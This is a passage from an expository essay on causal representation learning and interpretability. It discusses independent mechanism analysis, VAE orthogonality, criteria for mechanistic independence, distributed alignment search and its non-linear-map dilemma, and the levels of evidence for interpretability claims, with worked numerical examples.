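Gresele and colleagues narrow the choice by adding a condition on the generator, which they call independent mechanism analysis. They compare it to a party where several people talk at once and microphones record the mixture. Each person's position determines how their voice reaches the microphones, and nobody chooses a position to suit the other speakers. Similarly, latent variables should affect the image in ways that are not fitted to one another.

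This applies the second reading of the principle, no shared information, inside a single mechanism. Earlier tests of that reading compare the distribution of a cause with the mechanism that acts on it. They don't help here because the causes are unobserved, so anyone can rescale the recovered causes until they are evenly spread, and an even distribution has no features that could resemble the mechanism.

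The new criterion uses the Jacobian *J*, a matrix with one column per latent variable. Each column lists how fast every pixel changes as that variable changes. At each point,

score = sum over all columns of log(length of the column) − log |det *J*|

The determinant gives the area, or in higher dimensions the volume, of the slanted box that the columns span. The score is 0 if all columns are at right angles and positive otherwise. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so the first term is 0. Their determinant is 0.8, so the score is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so their score is 0.

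The score can distinguish the rotated generator from the true one. Suppose a picture has two pixels and the true generator copies one latent variable into each, which scores 0 everywhere. A generator that first applies the 45-degree rotation produces the same pictures, but it scores about 0.43 where both of its latent variables are 0.84. Gresele and colleagues prove more generally that, for generators that preserve angles, a rotation raises the average score unless it moves the axis of every variable that isn't bell-shaped onto another axis.

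The condition still allows strongly non-linear generators. For example, if one variable sets an object's distance from the centre of a picture and another sets its direction from the centre, the two variables always move the object at right angles to each other. In simulations with five and seven latent variables, a penalty on the score helped to recover the true variables. But there is no proof that the score always identifies them, and it can't do so if all the variables are normally distributed and their columns are always perpendicular and equally long, because any rotation of the variables then gives another solution with a score of 0.

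The argument for right angles is that independently chosen directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. In a colour portrait of 64 by 64 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. But real effects on photographs are not random directions. Suppose one variable brightens the whole portrait evenly and another lightens the hair, which fills a quarter of it. The cosine between their effects is 0.5, and the score, computed from the area that the two columns span, is about 0.14. Lighting and hair colour are separate mechanisms, yet a method that required a score of 0 would reject these variables. It might instead select a variable that brightens everything except the hair.

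VAE training pushes towards right angles even though nobody designed it to. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Embrace the Gap*. For each image, a standard VAE's encoder outputs an estimate and a margin of error for every latent variable, but it can't express that two errors are linked. If two variables have overlapping effects, raising one and lowering the other nearly cancels out, so their errors are linked and the encoder describes them wrongly. The training objective penalises this mismatch. When the decoder's assumed noise is very small,

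VAE objective ≈ log-likelihood − score

The slanted columns in the example would therefore incur a penalty of 0.22 nats. The proof assumes an invertible decoder, a very flexible encoder and as many pixels as latent variables. In a test on pictures of simple coloured shapes, which had far more pixels than latent variables, the best VAE recovered position, size and colour with correlations between 0.93 and 0.996.

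This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the VAE makes its own assumption, which the pictures roughly satisfied. Reizinger and colleagues left out shape and rotation, which are known to cause difficulties, and they suspect that the datasets in the larger study didn't satisfy the assumption. The same pressure might help explain why the face VAE had more meaningful clusters than the DCGAN, which had much the same layers. That is speculative, since the result concerns latent variables and the clusters consisted of channels.

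### Which pixels each factor changes

Independent mechanism analysis still requires the latent variables to be statistically independent, but hair colour and skin colour, for example, are not. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) drop this requirement in *Mechanistic Independence* and define factors only by what they do to the image. A factor can be a whole group of latent variables, such as everything about one object. The paper proposes four criteria.

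| Criterion | Requirement | Where it fails in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Disjointness | No two factors change the same pixel | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
| Mutual non-inclusion | Variables from different factors may share pixels, but neither's pixels all lie within the other's | An object visible only in its reflection |
| Sparsity gap | Mixing the factors always increases the total number of pixels that the variables change | Possible once factors share more than half of their pixels |
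| Higher-order separability (simplest case) | The image is a sum of separate pictures, one per factor | Most shadows, reflections and partial occlusions |

As an example of the sparsity gap, suppose two variables each change ten pixels and share three of them. A mixture of the two changes at least the 14 unshared pixels, even if their effects cancel on all the shared ones, so the original variables are the sparser description. If they share six pixels instead, a mixture could change only the eight unshared pixels, fewer than the ten each original changes, and the mixture may score better on the sparsity criterion.

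For each criterion, a theorem gives conditions under which the learned factors must match the true ones, except for their order and the way each factor is described internally. The true and learned factors must both satisfy the criterion and be equal in number. The learned decoder must cover all the true images, and both generators must be smooth and locally reversible. No true factor may split further into independent parts. The theorem for mutual non-inclusion also requires the learned decoder to be at least as sparse as the true generator and free of coincidental cancellations. The theorem for higher-order separability also requires the factors' effects to be non-linear enough to tell apart.

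When learned factors change disjoint sets of pixels, each true factor can affect only one of them. If it affected two, its effects would fall into two groups that don't overlap, and the factor could be split, which the theorem assumes is impossible. Without that assumption, the learned factors may not match the true ones. For example, suppose one true factor consists of the colours of the left and right earrings and another of the colours of a hat's crown and brim. A learned decoder could pair the left earring with the crown and the right earring with the brim, and each learned factor would still have its own pixels.

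These theorems replace an assumption about how often combinations occur with one about how the world makes pictures. The new assumption is also false for many photographs. Lamps and hair dye, for example, fail all four criteria in the table. Their effects overlap, and the lamp changes every pixel that the dye changes. Subtracting the right amount of the dye's effect from the lamp's gives a sparser variable, and the lamp multiplies the brightness of the hair instead of adding to it. Clustering influence maps failed for lighting for a similar reason, since lighting has no region to itself.

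The criteria are also hard to use in training. Matthes and colleagues call the sparsity gap intractable to optimise, so they tested a simpler method that penalises pairs of factors for affecting the same output. On synthetic data it worked when the factors overlapped little, but training ended in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

### Fixed channels and free coordinates

Researchers who study a trained network have its weights and data, which determine the set of states that a layer can reach. If they also consider only the network's own channels, the Cartesian-product definition gives a single finest division into exact modules.

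If two modules *A* and *B* share some channels, the shared channels are a module by themselves. For any two states of the layer, *s* and *t*, copying the values of *A* from *s* into *t* gives a state that occurs, because *A* is a module. Copying the values of *B* from this new state into *t* gives another state that occurs. It differs from *t* only in the shared channels, which now have their values from *s*. For example, if hair and eyebrows together form a module, and hair and beard do too, then so does hair alone. Different divisions can always be refined in this way until one remains.

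But large trained networks rarely have exact modules, and with approximate ones the errors of the two swaps can add up. Many researchers also look along directions that combine channels, and a layer can be a full product in several coordinate systems, as the twisted unit square showed. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which changes of coordinates are harmless. Suppose we have two on-off variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. We replace the first with *Y*₁, which is on when exactly one of the two is on, and keep the second as *Y*₂ = *X*₂. No information is lost, but switching *X*₁ off now means copying *Y*₂ into *Y*₁, so a simple intervention on one variable has become an operation that depends on both.

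Zaghw and colleagues prove that two kinds of change preserve every causal description built on a given set of blocks: re-expressing the values inside a block, and relabelling coordinates while keeping track of which block they belong to. Any change that isn't a combination of these breaks at least one such description. Experimenters can therefore intervene on a whole block as a stable unit without agreeing on the coordinates inside it. However, the theorem doesn't determine which blocks to start from.

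### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Interventions might seem to settle the choice of blocks. Distributed alignment search, for example, tests a proposed algorithm by learning a map, usually linear, under which swaps change the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a network can pass this test for any algorithm that solves the same task. They make five assumptions:

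- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An example with two prompts shows roughly how the matching works. Each prompt has its own hidden state, so the map can assign each state whatever value the algorithm's variable should have for that prompt. It might describe one state as (0, first prompt) and the other as (1, second prompt). The swap creates the hybrid (1, first prompt), which corresponds to no natural state. The map can therefore turn the hybrid into any hidden state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, so the swap succeeds using an algorithm that the map supplied.

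The experiments went beyond the theorem by including randomly initialised networks, which can't do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items match, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With the most complex map, more than 80 per cent of swaps in these networks gave the predicted answer, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Sutter and colleagues also used the task with Mary and John on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a flexible map, swaps worked perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size. A random network has not learned any method for finding the right name, so the match came from the flexibility of the map.

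One check did expose the problem, because the swaps often failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training. The proof guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. Testing on new names, objects or sentence types is therefore a much stronger test than testing on more examples of the same kind.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and the results depend on the network again. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in training, and their score roughly tracked the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern suggestive but admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis. Restricting the maps also assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions,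 so a linear search will miss any variables stored in another way.

Linear maps can also invent a variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the two values are

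man: gender −3, verb direction −1

woman: gender 3, verb direction −1

Both sentences have a singular subject, so the model continues both with "is". If we give the man's sentence the woman's value along the diagonal between the two directions, both numbers increase by 3 and the state becomes (0, 2). The value along the verb direction is now positive, so the model writes "are". This swap makes gender seem to control the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect.

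In this toy case, swapping each direction separately reveals the mistake. The gender neuron has no effect, and the verb direction has the same value in both sentences. In a real network, researchers would first have to notice that their variable combines two unrelated directions. *Parasite Features* reports such variables in trained models for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Using linear maps therefore makes the test informative but not conclusive. The shuffled answers and random maps that Saha and colleagues used are a useful safeguard, because researchers can use them to estimate how much separation a map can create by itself.

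### Evidence for each kind of claim

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: which things occur together, what happens when something is changed, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. The table applies these levels to claims about a group of hair channels.

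| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| These channels carry information about hair | A classifier can predict hair colour from their values |
| Changing them changes the hair | Swaps change the hair on average, over a stated range of inputs |
| This portrait would have had different hair | A rerun from the same input, with a clear rule for what stays fixed |
| The hair depends on them | Removing them changes the hair for the same input |
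| They are the only hair module | Evidence that rules out other divisions of a stated kind |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about how models work internally and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typically, a paper shows that changing a component changes the output, then calls that component "the" circuit for a behaviour, although other components might do just as well.

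The difficulty in the third row is the rule for what stays fixed. If a backup responds to the change, allowing or preventing that response can give different answers, each correct for a different question.

Some purposes don't require a unique division. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right block of variables, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variables inside it. For example, two divisions that differ only within the hair group are equally good for replacing all of the hair, but not for changing its colour while keeping its length.

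### Modules in the network and mechanisms in the world

A module is part of a network, while the mechanisms that Besserve and colleagues hoped to find are processes in the world, such as growing hair or dyeing it. Modules can fail to match these mechanisms even when every experiment works. Suppose that in all the training photographs a person's eyebrows match their hair. A generator might then have one module for both colours and no way to change them separately. Swaps would correctly show a single module. But people can dye their hair without dyeing their eyebrows, and no experiment inside the network would reveal this. The evidence would have to come from outside the network, from someone dyeing their hair or at least from an added photograph of a person who had.

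Mechanisms that are separate in the world also sometimes lack separate modules in a network. Lamps and hair dye are separate mechanisms, but a generator may not have a separate group of channels for each because of its training and architecture.

The theorems in this area address different questions, so they require different assumptions. Independent mechanism analysis and mechanistic independence are meant to recover the factors that produced the data, which requires assumptions about the world. Alignment search is used to describe what a network computes, and it relies on assumptions about how networks store information. Zaghw and colleagues define the factors that generated a network's activations separately from the concepts that a researcher extracts from those activations, and the two need not be the same.

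Joshi and colleagues doubt that there is a list of true concepts to recover from language models, and instead ask what a representation allows a researcher to do. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, two parts of a network may seem inseparable until someone tries a new kind of intervention, as Saha and colleagues did when they moved from single neurons to directions.

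Researchers can compare modules with mechanisms directly only if they know how the data were generated. The program that made the coloured shapes in the VAE experiment recorded each shape's true position, size and colour. The celebrity photographs had no such record of lighting, hair dye and cameras, so the swaps between portraits could only test how the generator was organised.
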